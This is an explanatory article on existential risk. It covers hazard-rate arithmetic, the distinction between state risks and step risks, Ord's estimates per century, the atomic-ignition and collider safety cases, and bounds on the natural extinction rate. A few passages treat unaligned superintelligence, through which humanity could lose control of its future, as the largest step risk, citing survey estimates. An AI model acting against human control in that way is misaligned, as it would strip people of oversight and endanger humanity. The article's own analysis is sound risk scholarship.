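# Natural state risks, anthropogenic state risks and anthropogenic step risks: three classes of existential risk and the timing of superintelligent AI

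## Existential risk, hazard rates and where the three classes come from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The event itself is called an existential catastrophe. Some of these catastrophes would leave survivors. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who surveyed existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020), described two examples in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. In one, a disaster wrecks civilisation and the environment so thoroughly that the survivors can never rebuild and remain foragers. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and humanity never gets free of it.

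The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, however horrible they are. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) graded risks by scope (one person, a local population or all of humankind) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and kept the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. He classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could recover from them. He judged a nuclear war between India and Pakistan similarly, though it might be terminal for the cities it hit.

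Bostrom defines an existential risk slightly differently from the definition above, as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the 2013 version he wrote of premature extinction and of potential for desirable future development, again for Earth-originating intelligent life and not for humans as such. The difference hardly matters for asteroids, but it could matter if humans die out and leave intelligent machines behind. Greaves compares several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds that extinction alone is a useful concept but leaves out some of the cases that worry people in the field.

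Probabilities of existential catastrophe express what the evidence supports at a given time, so they can change even if nothing in the world changes except what people know. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it could not rule out that outcome with the knowledge they had.

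### How a hazard rate accumulates

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Suppose that h stays constant, and cut a period of t years into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is about 1 − ht/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals shrink, that product approaches

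S(t) = exp(−ht),

where S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, survival over a century has probability exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, which leaves a chance of catastrophe of 9.5%. Simple multiplication would give 10%. The small gap arises because a world that has already had its catastrophe cannot have a second one. Over a thousand years the gap is no longer small: multiplication would give certain doom, whereas the formula gives a 37% chance of survival.

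Hazard rates from independent sources add, so asteroids, nuclear arsenals and other risks add up to a single background hazard. If the rate varies over time, the area under the curve of h replaces the product ht. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep that area finite. Holding the rate constant at a low level only postpones the catastrophe.

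Ord used the same arithmetic in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If every later century carried the same risk, the chance of surviving five of them would be about 40%, and of surviving ten about 16%. He concluded that a period this dangerous can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity either reduces the risk or fails. At 1% a century the period could last much longer, since the chance of surviving ten such centuries is about 90%. Ord calls the present period "the precipice", and Carl Sagan had earlier called it a "time of perils". The second phrase now also names the hypothesis that existential risk is high at present and will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through.

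Not every risk fits the picture of a rate that runs year after year. Some dangers come from doing a particular thing once. If that act causes a catastrophe with probability r, and a steady hazard h runs alongside it, the chance of getting through both is

(1 − r) × exp(−ht).

Mathematically, the distinction between state risks and step risks is little more than the fact that the time t appears in the second factor but not in the first. A century of risk at 0.1% a year, together with one act at r = 10%, leaves a survival probability of about 81%. Cutting the century to fifty years raises the second factor but does not directly change the first. The value of r may well depend on the date of the act, since people can prepare for it, but it need not depend on how long the act takes.

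### From kinds of outcome to dependence on time

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks by outcome into four classes which, like other early classifications, had little to do with time. A "bang" is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop beyond its present form. In a "shriek", it does develop, but only into a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a slow, irreversible drift in which an advanced civilisation loses nearly everything worth valuing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he revised the scheme and argued that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

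Sorting risks by origin is simpler, and Bostrom's 2002 paper already contains the elements of it. Bostrom thought that, apart from a large comet or asteroid impact, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, and certainly none that anyone could have done anything about. He named the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk and considered the later build-up of American and Soviet arsenals a much greater one. The atomic bomb is the central event in Ord's history. He told Fitch that it marked the point at which the risks humanity poses to itself (anthropogenic risks) rose above the natural background.

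Bostrom's two nuclear examples are both man-made, and both count as "bangs" in his 2002 scheme. But any danger of igniting the atmosphere ended within moments of the first nuclear explosion, while the danger from nuclear arsenals has lasted as long as the arsenals have. Classifying risks by origin or outcome does not capture this difference in duration.

Bostrom introduced the terms "state risk" and "step risk" in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits him with the distinction, though an earlier revision mentions a trace of it in Nick Beckstead's "How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future" (July 2013). A state risk comes from being in some condition, and its total grows with the time spent there. The entry gives the example of asteroids. If nobody deflects them,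 one of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition. The threat begins with the transition, and its size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes.

Bostrom used the distinction between state and step risks to ask whether we should want the world to change faster. He imagined a lever that could speed up or slow down large-scale change, mainly in technology and political institutions, while daily life went on at its usual pace. Someone worried mainly about state risks should choose to speed up, if she expects humanity to reach a later era with much less risk. If she worries mainly about step risks, she should focus on how well prepared humanity will be when it takes the step, and extra time may help with that. Bostrom thought step risks were the greater concern. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of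 notes for an online reading group on the book, reports his view that the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of creating it.

Ord adopts the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, using "transition risk" for what Bostrom calls step risk. In a question to Ord about the book, Fitch described state risks as those that humanity needs to meet as fast as possible and transition risks as those that it needs to manage as sustainably as possible. The first description is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the second is less precise than it sounds. According to the EA Forum entry, which is more careful, a step risk creates no presumption for or against postponing or prolonging the transition, because whether to do either depends on the particular risk.

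Stephen McAleese then combined the two ways of sorting, by origin and by dependence on time, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He wanted to know whether humanity would be safer if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field) came later, and for that purpose he had to compare risks that grow during a delay with risks that a delay might reduce. Two distinctions with two values each make four boxes, and he uses three:

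- natural state risks, such as asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions
- anthropogenic state risks, such as nuclear war and climate change
- anthropogenic step risks, such as the arrival of synthetic biology, advanced nanotechnology or superintelligence

A fourth class, natural step risks, would be empty because the steps are transitions that humanity makes by inventing or building something, and nature has no obvious counterpart.

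### Ord's estimates, sorted by class

McAleese took his numbers from Ord's *The Precipice*. The table gives Ord's probability that each source causes an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020, and the class McAleese assigns to that source.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate per century | Class in McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes, stellar explosions) | 1 in 10,000 | Natural state risk |
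| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Anthropogenic state risk |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Anthropogenic state risk |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Anthropogenic state risk |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Anthropogenic state risk |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Anthropogenic step risk |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | Anthropogenic step risk |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | Anthropogenic step risk |
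| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 | Anthropogenic step risk |

The second row's name doesn't match its class, but there is some sense in putting it there. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that humanity's long record of survival is weaker evidence about pandemics than about asteroids, because modern conditions have made people less safe from disease in some ways, while medicine and quarantine have made them safer in others. The risk is only 1 in 10,000, so the choice of class makes almost no difference to any total.

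The five state risks add up to 0.32% per century, or roughly 0.003% a year. The step risks other than AI come to a little over 8% if they are independent, and AI adds 10%. The sum of the step-risk rows is nearly sixty times the sum of the state-risk rows. The EA Forum entry reaches a similar conclusion with a rougher argument. It argues that most of the danger probably comes from moving to new conditions rather than staying in current ones, because anthropogenic risks make up most of the total and tend to be step risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks.

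That conclusion depends, however, on how each risk is classified. Engineered pandemics, for example, could arguably count as a state risk, because people can misuse the tools for making them for as long as those tools exist. Moving them into the state column would raise the state total from 0.32% to about 3.7%. The step total would still be larger, but by a factor of about four.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% in the AI row is the product of two guesses: about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if it does. The 20% is the relevant number for timing because it comes closest to the launch risk, the probability that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if someone creates it at a given time. However, the 20% is an average over every date this century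 on which that might happen. McAleese points out that Ord's estimate also assumes serious efforts to make AI safe, and that the risk would probably be far higher without them.

These figures are all Ord's own judgements, which he offers as a guide to orders of magnitude. The evidence behind them is very uneven. Estimates of natural risks can draw on craters, eruption records and the age of the species. There is no comparable evidence for the large entries lower down, and there cannot be. As Ord told Fitch, nobody can run hundreds of trials of an existential catastrophe and count the failures, so one has to reason from whatever evidence there is. Some people disagree with his figures. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, has criticised those for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

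Expert surveys show some of the spread in estimates. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed specialists in global catastrophic risk, whose answers put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. That is close to Ord's one in six, although his figure also covers catastrophes short of extinction. On AI, McAleese cites one survey in which experts on average gave an 18% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would cause an existential catastrophe, and another in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 18% assumes that such machines exist, so it should be compared with Ord's 20% rather than his 10%. Katja Grace and colleagues published a much larger survey in 2024, covering 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on how the question was phrased, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would lead to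 human extinction or something equally bad.

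## What makes a risk a state risk or a step risk

A state risk follows the survival formula exp(−ht), or its more general form in which h varies over time. Calculating the total risk requires knowing how long the dangerous condition lasts.

For a step risk, the total risk is r, the probability that the transition causes a catastrophe. It depends on how people make the transition and how well they have prepared for it. If two laboratories carry out the same dangerous experiment with the same precautions, they run the same risk, even if one finishes in a morning and the other takes a week.

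The practical rule for state risks follows from some simple arithmetic. Let the dangerous condition have hazard rate h₁, and let the condition that comes after it have hazard rate h₂. If humanity spends t years out of a total of T in the dangerous condition, the area under the hazard curve is

h₁t + h₂(T − t) = h₂T + (h₁ − h₂)t.

Each further year in the dangerous condition therefore adds h₁ − h₂ to the total risk. With rates of 0.1% and 0.02% a year, leaving one year sooner reduces the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. So a state risk is a reason to hurry if the next condition is safer, and the safer it is, the stronger the reason. If the next condition is just as dangerous, hurrying doesn't reduce the risk, and if it is more dangerous, there is a reason to stay. People can also lower h₁ without leaving the condition, for example by learning to deflect asteroids.

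For a step risk, delaying the transition by a year changes the total only if it changes r. The delay might lower r if researchers use the time to find and fix the dangers, raise r if it leaves the decision to more careless people, or make no difference. Knowing that something is a step risk is therefore no reason to hurry or to wait.

### The grid and its missing cell

McAleese's three classes fill all but one cell of a grid that crosses origin with dependence on time.

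| | State risk | Step risk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural origin | Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions | (none) |
| Human origin | The existence of nuclear arsenals | The first test of a new kind of bomb |

The top right cell is empty only because the definition limits steps to things that humans do. If a step were any one-time event that could destroy humanity, whatever its cause, many natural events would qualify. An asteroid on a known orbit makes a particular close pass on a particular date, and a particular star explodes only once. In each case, the danger comes with the event and doesn't build up evenly over the years before it.

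Asteroids as a group still behave like a state risk, because the separate impact dates of all the asteroids that astronomers have not yet found average out to a rate per year. This may be why the EA Forum entry on the distinction says only that natural risks are "typically" state risks.

Even on the looser definition, the cell matters little for questions of timing. Nobody can choose when or how an asteroid passes. People can only prepare, and they would want to do that under either label. Ord's estimate for all natural risks together is also so low that moving some of them into this cell would barely affect any total.

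The closest thing to an interesting natural step risk is a human act that exposes people to a danger they did not create. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, mentions that Active SETI, the deliberate sending of signals to other stars, could accidentally contact hostile aliens. Torres counts this as an anthropogenic risk, which seems right here because humans decide whether and when to send the signal.

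### Igniting the atmosphere

Some people feared that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the air. This was one of the purest step risks in history. A nuclear bomb heats the air around it so much that atomic nuclei in the air may react with one another and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make it react too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

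The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked through the problem in the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The reaction can sustain itself only if reacting nitrogen nuclei release more energy than the hot region loses as radiation, and they found that the losses were always greater. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and it troubled them that this ratio shrank as the starting temperature rose. But reaching the worrying temperatures would take bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. Even with such bombs, the electrons in the hot air would pass so much energy to light that a chain reaction would be impossible. The physicists still wanted more work on the subject, because they thought their argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

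The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates their report to April 1946, nine months after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, although some popular accounts place it before the test. But according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that ignition was impossible by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it at Los Alamos. If so, Bostrom's claim that the people who ran the test could not rule out ignition needs some qualification, because they had a calculation that ruled it out and the remaining risk was an error in that calculation.

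Waiting another year to set off the bomb would not have increased the danger of igniting the air, because a bomb does not heat the air until it explodes. The wait would have reduced the danger only if physicists had used the year to check their work. When the bomb exploded without igniting the air, it settled the question for bombs of that size. A much larger bomb would create new conditions and reopen the question, so this one step did not entirely remove the danger.

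Bomb calculations could be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American test on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

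### Colliders and the chance of a wrong calculation

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. Two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, gave rise to fears of three different catastrophes:

- The collisions might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical strange matter that converts ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself until it has consumed the Earth.
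- They might create a black hole that swallows the planet.
- They might disturb the vacuum of space, which may not be in its lowest energy state, and start a bubble of "true vacuum" that expands at the speed of light and in which life apparently could not exist.

The main reassurance is that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere and on the Moon, often with far more energy than a collider can provide, and both have survived. For the RHIC, one group of physicists used cosmic-ray data to put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

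Another group, led by Wit Busza, calculated an upper bound on the risk of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and described this as "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider dispute, reports that after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems in the analysis, the group changed the bound to 1 in 50,000 and stopped offering a view on how much risk would be acceptable.

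Ord and his co-authors think there is a general problem with such figures. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

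The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The strangelet argument for the RHIC took about thirty steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. If an error meant even a one in a million chance of disaster, that would add 3 in a billion to the risk, more than the entire published bound.

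After the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw in an argument that many people had relied on. The survival of the Earth is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because anyone around to consider the evidence must live on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this effect and still got a figure of less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held up.

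*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the LHC. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote one of the collider's main safety analyses, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small figure is almost useless as a guide to the total risk, because the chance of a mistake in the assessment is vastly greater.

The weakest part of the argument is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety case fails. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and people perform many harmless experiments without one. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and that its safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. For the LHC to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given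 a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument. A critic could reasonably think the true figure is far lower, but would be relying mainly on a judgement about physics experiments in general rather than on the tiny probabilities in the safety report.

Extra time to prepare for a step lowers r if people use it to find independent reasons to think the step is safe, because several independent arguments are less likely to all be wrong than a single one. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's analysis of black holes is an example. They argue that such black holes would evaporate. If that is wrong, black holes that lasted would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already be evident from those that cosmic rays produce. If that is wrong too, any black hole that could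 consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Colliders are harder to classify than the Trinity test. Switching one on is a step, but the published bounds for the RHIC are rates per year of operation, like those for a state risk. If the laws of nature make such collisions reliably fatal, the collider is a step risk, because the danger falls almost entirely on the first day. It is a state risk if each collision has a tiny, independent chance of producing a strangelet, because the total risk then grows for as long as the machine runs. Vacuum decay can also be either natural or anthropogenic. It could happen spontaneously, which would be a natural state risk, or a human experiment could trigger it.

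### A step that opens a lasting state

The invention of nuclear weapons was a step that began a lasting state. Whether the danger of nuclear war belongs to the step or the state depends on when someone is deciding. Someone deciding in 1940 whether to build the bomb should include all the later years of danger in the risk of building it. A policymaker today cannot undo the invention and so has only the state risk to deal with. Including the danger under both headings in the same total would count it twice.

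For steps like this one, the effect of delay depends on what will end the dangerous state. Suppose the state begins in year s and some independent development makes it safe in year T. The exposure is T − s years, so each year of delay removes a year of danger. But if people only start working out how to live with the weapons after they have them, and always need L years to do it, the exposure is L years whenever the state begins, and delay only postpones it.

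Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help much either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper on how the speed of technological progress affects survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower at first, but humanity would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs, carbon-heavy industrialisation and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably become inevitable.

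*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* mentions that synthetic biology could one day enable anyone to cause an existential catastrophe, so the technology may be another step of this kind.

### Steps taken again and again

Suppose an experiment has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and laboratories run ten a year for fifty years. The chance of surviving all 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. A hazard rate of 1% a year over the same period gives 1 − exp(−0.5), which is also about 39%. The annual figures alone therefore don't distinguish this series of step risks from a state risk.

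If there is a fixed list of 500 experiments, finishing it in ten years instead of fifty leaves the total risk at 39%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute this picture to the economist Charles Jones, who modelled risky technological development as a game of Russian roulette. In that model, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the risk, but cancelling the later ones lowers it. If laboratories will instead go on running ten experiments a year until somebody changes the rules, the total risk depends on how many years that takes, so there is a reason to change the rules soon, as with any other state risk.

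*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* retells Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are useful technologies, but a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. This can likewise be treated as a step risk, because the danger comes with each draw, or as a state risk, because a civilisation that draws at a steady pace has a yearly hazard rate.

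The 39% figure is correct only if each experiment carries an independent risk. Often the uncertainty is about a fact of nature that is the same every time, as it was with the atmosphere. If there is a 0.1% probability that this kind of experiment is always fatal, and otherwise it is always harmless, then 500 experiments carry a total risk of 0.1%, all of it from the first. Multiplying the risk of one experiment by the number of experiments would overstate the danger by a factor of 500.

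### A difference of kind or of description

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put state and step risks into one formula. They represent technology by a single level A, which rises at speed v. If the hazard rate h(A) depends only on the level, every level is a state. Getting from A to A + dA takes dA/v years, so this stretch adds h(A) dA/v to the area under the hazard curve. Doubling the speed halves the risk from that stretch.

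In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed as well:

h = v^ζ f(A).

Here f(A) measures how dangerous the developments at level A are, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the danger responds to speed. The stretch from A to A + dA now adds v^(ζ−1) f(A) dA to the risk. When ζ = 0, the risk is a pure state risk. When ζ = 1, the speed cancels, as it does for a fixed list of experiments, and the risk is a pure step risk. When ζ is between 0 and 1, going faster reduces the risk, but less than it does for a pure state risk. When ζ is above 1, going faster increases the risk, because experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another.

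A risk can fall anywhere on a continuous scale between a pure state risk and a pure step risk. Every transition takes some time and has a hazard rate during that time, which may be very high, so a step can be seen as a very short state. But going through a step twice as fast doubles its hazard rate, so the total risk stays the same. A transition that exposes people to a constant danger until they complete it is a state risk, even if everyone calls it a transition.

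The scale does have a sharp break between pure state risks and all others. If technological development stops completely, v is zero and any hazard with ζ above 0 vanishes. A pure state risk continues, and given enough time it will cause a catastrophe. A reader's comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises this issue about an economic growth model that appeared to imply the hazard rate would stay constant during a thousand-year halt in growth. The commenter expected the rate to drop almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. How far it would drop depends on how much of the present danger comes from things that already exist.

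Whether a danger would continue if nobody did anything new is a factual question, which gives the distinction some real content. The danger from nuclear arsenals would continue, so it is a state risk, while the danger of igniting the atmosphere would not. Much of the rest is a matter of description, such as whether to measure risk per year or per experiment, and whether to attribute the risk of a state to the step that began it, and these choices should depend on the decision at hand.

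Most real situations involve both state risk and step risk. According to a later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, there can be a limit to how fast technology should grow to minimise risk when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. But as long as there is any state risk, the growth rate that minimises risk is above zero.

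### Other ways to sort the same risks

Other researchers sort risks by the points at which people could stop them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. If c, g and e are the chances that a risk gets past each layer, given that it got past the ones before, the probability of extinction is

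p = c × g × e.

Each risk then gets three labels, for its origin, how the damage grows and how it finally causes human extinction. The table shows four of their examples. The last column, which is not part of their scheme, shows how each risk depends on time.

| Scenario | Origin | How the damage grows | How it ends the species | Dependence on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Global from the start | Ruins the habitat | State |
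| A false alarm starts a nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | A few large jumps | Ruins the habitat | State |
| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | A few large jumps | Removes a vital capability | State |
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malice | Many smaller steps | People carry it everywhere | State, once the tools exist |

Both nuclear scenarios are state risks from the same weapons, but they call for different precautions. Better warning systems would help against a false alarm, and diplomacy would help against an escalating war. The distinction between state and step risks doesn't help in choosing between these precautions or deciding which defence to improve. For the choice of defence, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest comparing how many times a given effort could halve each of c, g and e. For a large asteroid, g is close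 to 1 because the damage is global at once, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on trying to contain the damage.

Their formula gives little information about timing, because they define p for a chosen period, such as the years until 2100, and the dependence on time is hidden in c. For a state risk, c grows as the period gets longer, while for a step risk it jumps when the period becomes long enough to include the step. The two schemes therefore work well together. The distinction between state and step risks helps show what happens during a delay, and the formula helps show what people could usefully do with it.

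Torres sorts risks by the agents who might cause them and by whether they would do so through "error" or "terror". One thought experiment compares a world with many species-destroying technologies and peaceful inhabitants with a world with only one such technology and warlike inhabitants. A list of technologies would make the peaceful world look more dangerous, although its inhabitants are much less likely to destroy themselves. The hazard rate of a state risk can likewise rise over time while the technology stays the same, because more people get hold of it or some of them become more willing to use it.

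Disaster researchers often separate a hazard, such as an eruption, from exposure (who and what is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a 2018 typology by Liu and others likewise tries to look "beyond hazards". This approach helps identify conditions that would never kill everyone on their own. A regional war, for example, can make a pandemic more dangerous by weakening the international cooperation needed to fight it, but the war has no obvious place in a grid of separate risks. The approach also shows that even the hazard rate of a natural state risk depends partly on people. Supervolcanoes will erupt as often as they always have, but an eruption that ruins several harvests is much less likely to be an existential catastrophe if the survivors have enough stored food.

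## Natural state risks: how low the background rate must be

One way to estimate the natural hazard rate is to list the hazards, estimate the chance that each will kill everyone, and add up the results. But the list may be incomplete. Scientists didn't confirm that asteroids cause impact craters until 1960, and didn't propose that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs until 1980. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees no particular sign that we are running out of natural threats to discover.

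However, undiscovered hazards also threatened earlier humans, and humanity has survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes, known and unknown.

### How survival limits the rate

Let p be the chance that natural causes wipe out humanity in a given year, and suppose that p has stayed the same since the species began. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. The chance of surviving that long is

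(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ exp(−200,000p).

At p = 1 in 10,000, the probability of survival, exp(−200,000p), is about 1 in 500 million, so a rate that high is hardly credible. Setting the probability to one in a million and taking logarithms gives p = 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. For a probability of one in ten, p = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. The table shows the bounds for four possible starting points.

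| Start of the record | Length in years | Survival less likely than 1 in 10 if p is above | Survival less likely than 1 in a million if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

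The two million years in the last row are weaker evidence about the prospects of a single species than two million years of *Homo sapiens* alone would be. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and several species of *Homo* have died out.

These bounds give the probability of a record this long if the rate has a certain value. Working out the probability that the true rate is high also requires a view about which rates were plausible beforehand. If all rates seemed equally plausible, the two probabilities are equal, and the 200,000-year record leaves a 10% probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. Someone who already thought low rates more plausible would get a smaller probability.

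An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century, and an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks is just below the tightest bound in the table.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias, which weakened the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders, could also make these bounds too low. If thousands of planets had people on them and a hazard destroyed most of these populations, the few that remained would all have an unbroken record of survival and might wrongly conclude that they were safe.

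The reply is that the length of our record of survival is still informative. On a very dangerous planet, the few species that live long enough to study their own past will mostly be those that learned to do it quickly, so they will usually find a short record. Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with a model in which a species must take a further step, such as acquiring language or science, before it can observe its own history. They first assumed that the step happens at random, at a constant rate. Suppose it takes a million years on average and the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Nearly every species would die out before taking the step, and the few that took it would do so after about 1,000 years on average. A survival record of 200,000 years would therefore be very surprising under these assumptions.

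The worst case for this model is one where the step is extremely slow. Among species that do become observers, the chance of a record at least t years long then works out to

(1 + pt) exp(−pt),

where the uncorrected formula has only the second factor. With t = 200,000, the one-in-a-million bound loosens from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the one-in-ten bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. Survivorship bias cannot do more damage than this if the step happens at a constant rate.

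It can have a much larger effect if the step takes a fixed time. Suppose every species needs exactly 195,000 years to become able to study its past. All observers will then find a record at least that long, however dangerous their planet is, so only the remaining 5,000 years of the human record count as evidence about the extinction rate. A rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would be easily consistent with surviving those 5,000 years.

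Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed timetable is implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. (They give 1 in 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The bias can arise only if arriving early is even less likely than that. Models with many random steps in a row can also produce a serious bias, but they need about sixteen steps, which makes the chance of becoming observers within 10,000 years less than one in a trillion.

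They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The gap between these groups of the same species is more than 100,000 years, so modern behaviour doesn't seem to have emerged on a fixed timetable.

This evidence is helpful but limited, because people who could make art were still far from able to date fossils. Science probably needed farming first, and farming may have needed the warm, stable climate of roughly the last 10,000 years. If that is right, humans had to wait for the climate, and we can learn little from part of their record. But there was another warm period between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, which might have given them an earlier chance. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he finds the theory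 of observer selection confusing, and that some versions of it could cause problems for claims in his book.

### Checks against other species and known hazards

The fates of other species are less open to this bias, because humans would be here to study them either way. One relatively high estimate of the mammal extinction rate is 1.8 per million species each year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. All these figures are consistent with the upper bound, although our ancestors probably drove some of their relatives extinct, and those extinctions would count as anthropogenic rather than natural.

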